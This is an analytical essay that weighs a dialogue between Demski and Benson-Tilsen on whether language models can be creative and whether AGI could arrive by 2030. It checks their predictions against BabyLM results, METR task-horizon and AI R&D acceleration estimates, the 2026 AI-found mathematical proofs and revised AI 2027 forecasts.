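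The other reason is that evolution selects whole organisms, so it can favour a genetic change that subtly alters thinking even if the benefit takes twenty years to appear. Machine learning mostly can't, because it is biased towards short, easily scored tasks. Researchers add to this bias by testing ideas in small training runs, which reveal only the problems that appear at that scale. Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that quick feedback is also a great advantage, and expected humans to reach AGI about a million times faster than evolution did, but he predicted lopsided systems along the way. Demski agreed with all of this.

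The argument from missing text is good against models that only imitate. It is weaker against reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because nobody needs to have written the false starts down. The model produces its own, and training reinforces the attempts that reach a correct answer. The argument about rewards still applies, because the model still learns from problems that a computer can mark. It gives us reason to expect models to be very strong in subjects like mathematics and programming, and much less so elsewhere.

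### Is creativity a matter of degree?

Demski's main objection was that "creativity" and "originariness" have no sharp boundary. In a literal sense, even a calculator goes beyond human knowledge when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. We therefore have to judge which extensions of known ideas count, and his "god of the gaps" worry came from how loose that judgement is.

He tried to replace the word with three more definite questions. The first was whether models can combine concepts they have learned in useful new ways. He thought they could to a limited extent, and that larger models would do it better. The second was whether they can form new concepts while working in an unfamiliar area, so that their understanding improves as they go. He was less sure about this, and his answer might have been "basically not at all". He expected improvement on it to come mostly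 from deliberate invention. The third was whether models ever innovate. He cited an online thread in which Cole Wyeth, arguing the sceptical side, had accepted one example as convincing though not very exciting.

Demski took Benson-Tilsen to believe that models had no fluid intelligence (the ability to work out new things, as opposed to using knowledge already acquired). Benson-Tilsen denied saying so. He credited a trained model with a "tiny but nonzero" amount, and the whole system that trains it with somewhat more. So both men accepted that the amount was small but above zero in 2025, and the question was whether it would grow quickly. Benson-Tilsen closed by asking for evidence on this point. Demski replied that he had wanted to argue that a wave of AI-assisted innovation would make up for any lack of creativity in current models, but he saw that on some definitions, models with no creativity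 could not produce such a wave.

### Connecting the Dots

Demski's evidence that language models have a little creativity was the experiment mentioned earlier, in which models inferred a computer function from its inputs and outputs. He had talked to an author but hadn't read the paper, and Benson-Tilsen suspected he had skimmed the abstract. The paper's details help settle who was right.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on facts that together implied something no single fact stated. In one task, they replaced the names of five large cities with meaningless labels such as "City 50337". The training examples contained only distances and directions from these cities to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 could then name the hidden city 56% of the time. It could also often pick out a typical food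 eaten there.

Another task used 19 simple arithmetic functions, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down. GPT-3.5 received only inputs and outputs, with each function under a random six-letter name. It could then write correct definitions for most of the simple functions, including unusual ones like *x* + 883, but struggled with more complex formulas. It beat the baseline by only 6% when composing two of the functions, and by only 20% when adding or subtracting them. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable and doubt that models of that generation would show it in more complicated realistic settings.

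Benson-Tilsen thought the model had attached a new label to a concept it already had, which is the easy half of what the child does with the chair. This is plainly correct for the cities, because GPT-3.5 knew about Paris before anyone called it City 50337. It is nearly as good a description of the functions. It fits less well for one task, in which the researchers gave the model examples from two functions mixed together, without naming the functions or hinting that there were two. The model could then identify the pair in a multiple-choice question more often than the baseline, though its absolute performance was poor. It had no label to work with, so it must have inferred some structure, but that structure was made of familiar parts, such as subtracting 1 and multiplying by 3.

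The paper therefore supports Demski's claim that models can learn things their training data never states. It doesn't show them forming a new concept, and the weak results on combining functions suggest that models in 2024 could do little with what they had inferred.

### Learning from a child's supply of words

Demski gave more weight to the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. Before BabyLM changed his mind, he thought models needed so much data because their architecture couldn't represent human concepts, so they had to memorise many cases where a person learns one rule.

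*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round of the competition, held in 2023. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, and modern language models typically train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Entrants could train their models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. More than half of the text the organisers provided was transcribed or scripted speech. The winning models outperformed Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words, on the competition's tests of grammar and language understanding.

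Demski summarised the results as showing that models could reach GPT-2's level of competence with a human amount of data. He argued that if small academic teams could do that, a well-funded effort might reach GPT-4's level or higher. Benson-Tilsen answered, "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?" He considered data efficiency a side issue, but said that if a model matched GPT-4 after training on about ten times as many books as a well-read person reads in a lifetime, he would find it very strange and would shorten his timeline somewhat.

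Later rounds show which abilities models can learn from a small number of words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, but fell short on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winning design on the overall average. In the third round, the organisers limited entrants to about ten passes through the data, because they thought it implausible that a child hears the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times. Extra passes had improved scores in 2024, and Demski had named them as part of the reason the models succeeded.

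More damaging to Demski's argument, Charpentier and colleagues found that this amount of data, though enough for models to learn grammar, was too small for robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new pattern from examples in the prompt. They cite research suggesting that the internal mechanism for in-context learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In-context learning is close to the ability Demski was least sure about, forming new concepts while working in an unfamiliar area.

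BabyLM's fourth round, scheduled for 2026, keeps the same limits, and its entries show modest gains. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a model that learns how to divide words into pieces. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 78.2 on BLiMP, against 74.7 for a standard GPT-2 design trained on the same data. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) presents a model that held the top score in that track on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge. It scored 59.5, where guessing gives 50.

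BabyLM's results refute the view Demski gave up, at least for grammar. They provide little evidence about whether a scaled-up effort would reach GPT-4's level, because the entries are tiny by commercial standards. No entry has come near that level in four years of competition.

### Benson-Tilsen's predictions

When Demski asked for concrete predictions, Benson-Tilsen copied out three that he had made in a comment under his 2023 essay. Within the next few years, he thought, language models probably would not:

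- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant to mathematicians as the ones human mathematicians create;
- do insightful science on their own;
- perform as well as current models with 300 times less training data.

He later thought that he should have written "1,000 or 3,000 times less data". He meant ten times the number of books that a smart, well-read person reads by the age of 40. If such a person reads 50 books a year for 30 years, at 100,000 words each, the total is 150 million words, and ten times that is 1.5 billion. A training set of two trillion words is about 1,300 times as large. No BabyLM result comes close to closing that gap, so this prediction still held at the end of 2026.

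The two predictions about mathematics and science were challenged much sooner. A commenter was surprised that the dialogue never mentioned AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a computer program, scores each new version with an automatic test, and then repeats the process on the best versions. It found a way to multiply certain matrices with fewer multiplications, and better ways to pack hexagons into a larger hexagon. It also sped up some of the code used to train Google's models by 23% on average, which cut total training time by 1%.

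Benson-Tilsen asked whether any of the improvements came from something other than "chewing through bits of algebraicness", apparently meaning searching through possibilities in an area where the rules are already explicit. The commenter didn't think so, and Benson-Tilsen concluded that the system revealed little about AGI. Demski wasn't impressed either, saying that language models obviously make brute-force search more efficient, but that it was unclear how far this could go.

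Months later, a reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether AI solutions to two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed his mind. He replied, "Very little / hard to evaluate," and said he hadn't examined the results. He distinguished proving something new from thinking of a concept that mathematicians then find interesting. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians started taking many concepts directly from models' reasoning and building theory on them, but he said even this might turn out to be possible without much progress towards general intelligence.

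Benson-Tilsen hadn't changed his standard by this point, because his prediction had always been about concepts. The last qualification is harder to defend, because he had told the first commenter that producing mathematical concepts originarily would be a fairly strong sign of general intelligence. If he can also discount that sign once it appears, Demski's worry about the god of the gaps is justified.

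### The proofs of 2026

The Erdős problems were minor compared with those AI solved next. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. The same month, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

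The prediction about insightful science has failed on any ordinary reading, at least if mathematics counts as science. People still chose the problems, but a mathematician who solves a famous problem someone else posed gets full credit for insight.

The prediction about concepts is harder to judge, because a proof can settle a major question using only known methods. The origin of the method behind the Navier–Stokes proof is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and denies that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a human plan with extraordinary skill, which is much less than originating one. Even if the agents found the method themselves, as OpenAI's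 account implies, it could still be a combination of existing techniques.

VP ≠ VNP is different because two companies' systems produced proofs at almost the same time. This may mean that the necessary ideas were already available to any system strong enough to combine them. But human mathematicians also make simultaneous discoveries, and nobody takes that as a sign that they lack originality. The question dates from the late 1970s, so the systems did not have to invent the central definitions. By early December, mathematicians had had less than two weeks to find out whether the proofs contained concepts useful elsewhere.

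These proofs would count against Benson-Tilsen's position even if they all only recombined known methods. Demski based his argument about the deductive closure of human knowledge on recombination, which has turned out to achieve much more than "chewing through algebraicness" suggests. Demski also predicted that systems would form useful intermediate concepts, and it would be strange if they had formed none while solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

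Benson-Tilsen could still reasonably reply that computers can check answers most easily in mathematics, so his account of what training rewards would lead us to expect the greatest success there. He had also written that current AI could be at most two of three things at once: interesting, superhuman and general. The 2026 proofs are interesting and superhuman. To show that the systems behind them are also general, we would need comparable discoveries in fields where no proof checker can verify a model's answers.

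## Could AI-assisted research produce superintelligence by 2030 anyway?

Another of Demski's arguments didn't require language models to have original ideas, because people would supply them. He imagined that three more years of progress produced only a better "sponge" for existing human knowledge. Researchers could still use it to search everything published about AI, combine the good ideas and turn them into working code.

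Demski thought a bottleneck between ideas and implementation had always slowed AI research. A professor of cognitive architecture (the design of whole artificial minds) may have a vision that takes several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI could build it in a few weeks, the professor would soon know whether it worked and could try something else. Researchers could also combine the good ideas from fifty years of separate papers in one system, and Demski expected capabilities to rise very rapidly if they did.

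### Rare ideas and fast code

Benson-Tilsen agreed that such tools would speed up research, but thought they probably wouldn't much more than double the speed of the research that leads to AGI. The ideas he thought were missing require deep familiarity with a problem and a long struggle, so a researcher with ten times as much free time doesn't have ten times as many. He also thought that OpenAI and its competitors weren't working on the relevant problems, so it wouldn't matter if they worked three times faster.

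How much AI can speed up research depends on how much of the work is implementation. If coding takes half of the time and AI makes it instantaneous, research goes only twice as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, coding must have taken 90% of the time. The size of the speedup matters a lot in the Erlang model that Benson-Tilsen suggested. If three ideas are missing and one arrives per decade on average, the chance of having all three within five years is 1.4%. That chance rises to 8% if ideas arrive twice as fast and 88% if they arrive ten times as fast.

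Demski asked why the missing ideas should be once-in-a-lifetime insights. In his experience, someone trying to speed up a typical algorithm can find a few improvements that together make it 10 or 100 times as fast. He expected AI to be one of the easier fields, because language models still had plenty of room for improvement and researchers can try an idea and see if it works. This is a good reason to expect fast progress on whatever a quick trial can measure. But Benson-Tilsen replied that quick trials steer researchers away from abilities that take years to show their value, a problem that easy testing doesn't solve.

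### Why Demski's forecast bunched before 2030

Benson-Tilsen noticed that Demski seemed to think AGI was much more likely to arrive in the next five years than afterwards. He contrasted this with drawing from an urn that offers the same 10% chance every year. If the yearly hazard *h* (the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already) is constant, the chance of arrival within five years is 1 − (1 − *h*)⁵. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that in 2030 the hazard drops to a third of its earlier level.

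| Chance by 2030 | Constant yearly hazard | Chance by 2035, same hazard | Chance by 2035, hazard drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.9% | 51% | 38% |
| 50% | 12.9% | 75% | 60% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 84% | 70% |

Demski expected a drop because growth in computing power would slow. He cited an estimate by Vladimir Nesov that the raw compute of a leading training system was growing about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Continuing at that rate beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars and use too much electricity, and growth might already falter after 2028. If it slowed to 1.5-fold a year, an increase that used to take one year would take about three. Demski added that if nothing extraordinary had happened by then, that would be some evidence that deep learning wasn't the right approach.

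Benson-Tilsen found this baffling. He thought the probability should spread smoothly over many years, since we might need anywhere from a little more algorithmic work to a huge amount. He asked why the probability should drop sharply if one more increase in compute wasn't enough. Demski replied that the drop came from money and talent becoming scarce, and that his beliefs about how much compute was needed would change more gradually.

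Some drop is reasonable, since a collapse in investment would slow all AI research. But Demski gave scaling alone at most a 10% chance, even though training runs would grow 568-fold by July 2030. At least 50 of his 60 percentage points therefore depended on something else, mostly new methods. People don't stop inventing methods when budgets stop growing, since a flat budget still pays for as many experiments each year as before. Demski's own figures suggest a gradual decline more than a sudden one.

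Later evidence also favours the slope. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, guessed that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though they were extremely uncertain. Models still kept improving. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR later studied Anthropic's research and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the company's faster progress. A funding collapse would still slow the search for better methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, but it wouldn't end it.

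### One or two more changes of method

Near the end of the dialogue, Demski tried to forecast the next few years step by step. He expected that, without any major invention, models would use tools better, work with longer texts and handle somewhat more complicated problems. He compared the limits on complexity to those of image generators, which could already draw a few people well but still produced tangled limbs in a crowd. He didn't think Benson-Tilsen would object to any of this. In AI 2027, such progress in programming and agency is enough to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

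By Demski's count, companies had made a major change in training about every two years: learning from human feedback in 2022 and from verifiable rewards in 2024. He expected these changes to come faster once AI became a real help to researchers, but people would have to make the next one or two largely without its help. An explosion before 2030 would therefore happen only if one or two more changes were enough to produce AI capable of major innovation, or if scaling alone produced it before the money ran out around 2028. He wasn't sure that this was plausible, and lowered his probability from 50% to about 30%.

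If we reuse his 10% limit for scaling alone, the other route needs a probability of at least 20% to reach that total. Benson-Tilsen still couldn't see where this came from. He thought it required us to be close to general intelligence already and the companies to be making the relevant kind of progress, and he had heard little evidence for either. Demski was right to lower his number, because AI can't speed up the inventions that first make it useful for inventing things.

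### Are the models too bad at acting?

In the top comment under the dialogue, Cole Wyeth argued that Benson-Tilsen had missed the best objection. People can argue about whether models reason like graduate students, but a superintelligence has to be good at *doing* things, and Wyeth thought the models of 2025 were terrible at this. When Claude ran a vending-machine business, it made decisions that a high-school student would have avoided. Gemini had finished a Pokémon game, but only with people adapting its supporting software along the way, and no model had finished one with fixed software. Wyeth suspected that serious research also needs agency, and that this weakness would therefore eventually hold up automated research.

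Benson-Tilsen didn't accept this argument in support of his position. He expected reinforcement learning to fix many such failures fairly soon, and said he wouldn't be very surprised by AI that could manage vending machines or drive cars. He added that chess programs had beaten people decades earlier by searching through possible actions, which he considered a frightening amount of agency already. Wyeth replied that agency in chess isn't agency in the real world. Another reply was that Claude's Pokémon results were impressive for a model not trained on such games. Wyeth thought a general agent should cope with tasks it wasn't trained on, and that companies had surely been trying to train agents for some time.

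Wyeth said he would change his mind and "buy into the short timelines view" at 75% or more if models could do realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours.

METR measures something close to this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method: METR times human experts on a set of tasks, fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time, and takes the point where the curve crosses 50% as the model's time horizon. GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a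 person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Those figures are consistent with the earlier one, since fifteen months of doubling at that rate would take GPT-5's horizon to 41 hours.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times barely affect the doubling rate but could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, which is still above Wyeth's range.

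But Wyeth asked for *realistic* tasks. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR warns that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Data from the companies' own use of AI are more realistic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the horizons at which models succeed 80% of the time, and calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for an employee. So the models have nominally passed Wyeth's test, but probably not in the form he intended.

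### How much faster are the labs now?

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

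Both numbers are shaky. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4, as Lorica points out. The index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasons for the 80%.

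If the estimate is right, individual researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
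3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps growing. Cotra's rough guess for October 2026 is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain. But step 2 assumes that Anthropic didn't give its researchers much more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks a company with faster researchers would have given them much more. In his model, algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so tripling progress takes 7.4 times the labour if compute is fixed, but only 4.2 times if compute doubles. After accounting for the extra compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

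These choices make a large difference. If the pace is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace is 1.4 and AI accounts for half of the increase, the figure is only 1.2. Tadepalli's argument makes Demski's compute limit more important again, because if faster research needs ever more experiments, a shortage of chips would slow it down.

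### How the forecasts moved

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure later revised to 75%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the scenario's 85%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved that to mid-2030, very close to the deadline in Demski's forecast.

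In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Three months later METR's report appeared, and the forecasters' next post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), moved the group's dates much earlier. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. With a SAR, a company would do better using only AI researchers than using the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

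METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, so the new forecast isn't independent support for the report. In August, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. They concluded that the model was wrong but couldn't say how. They then reused it, keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold figure, and got a median of February 2027 for SAR. Their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. Such a large surprise is a reason to expect faster progress and also to doubt the measurement, which could reasonably have come out at 1.1.

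Naam argues that forecasts like these predict far more than AI is actually doing inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the task horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario is 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure, and from June to October OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the scenario predicts. This is a good objection to extrapolating from METR's chart, but a weaker one to the new SAR forecast, which depends mainly on how fast Anthropic is improving its models. However, the public evidence for that rate of improvement also comes mostly from benchmarks.

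### Does a faster lab refute Benson-Tilsen?

It doesn't refute what he wrote. He said he was making almost no claim about how fast OpenAI and similar companies could do "whatever they're currently doing". Even if we count all of Anthropic's work as research towards AGI, the estimates of AI's contribution, 1.2 to 1.7, are below his threshold of 2. Cotra's tenfold figure doesn't exceed it either, because it describes researchers' labour and his threshold was for the pace of research. The estimates may not stay below 2, though, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

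The problem with this defence is that if none of the companies' work counts as relevant, no measurement of their speed could change his mind. He needs some way to recognise relevant research before it produces AGI. He could use Demski's count of major new training methods. The two Demski listed came 22 months apart. If researchers with AI assistants started finding one every six months, it would be hard to maintain that AI only speeds up the wrong work. A rising capability index can't show that AI is speeding up relevant research, because many small improvements would raise it too.

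Tests of judgement give Benson-Tilsen more support. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of their designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By contrast, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. Demski had this kind of improvement in mind when he said that anyone can sit down and speed up an algorithm.

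AI models' weak judgement doesn't rule out Demski's route, since he relied on people for the ideas. But implementation has to take almost no effort, and even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index fell short of its standard for an employee. The need for human judgement also limits the speed-up. If choosing what to investigate takes a fifth of a research team's time and only people can do it well, the team can never go more than five times as fast, however good the models become at everything else.
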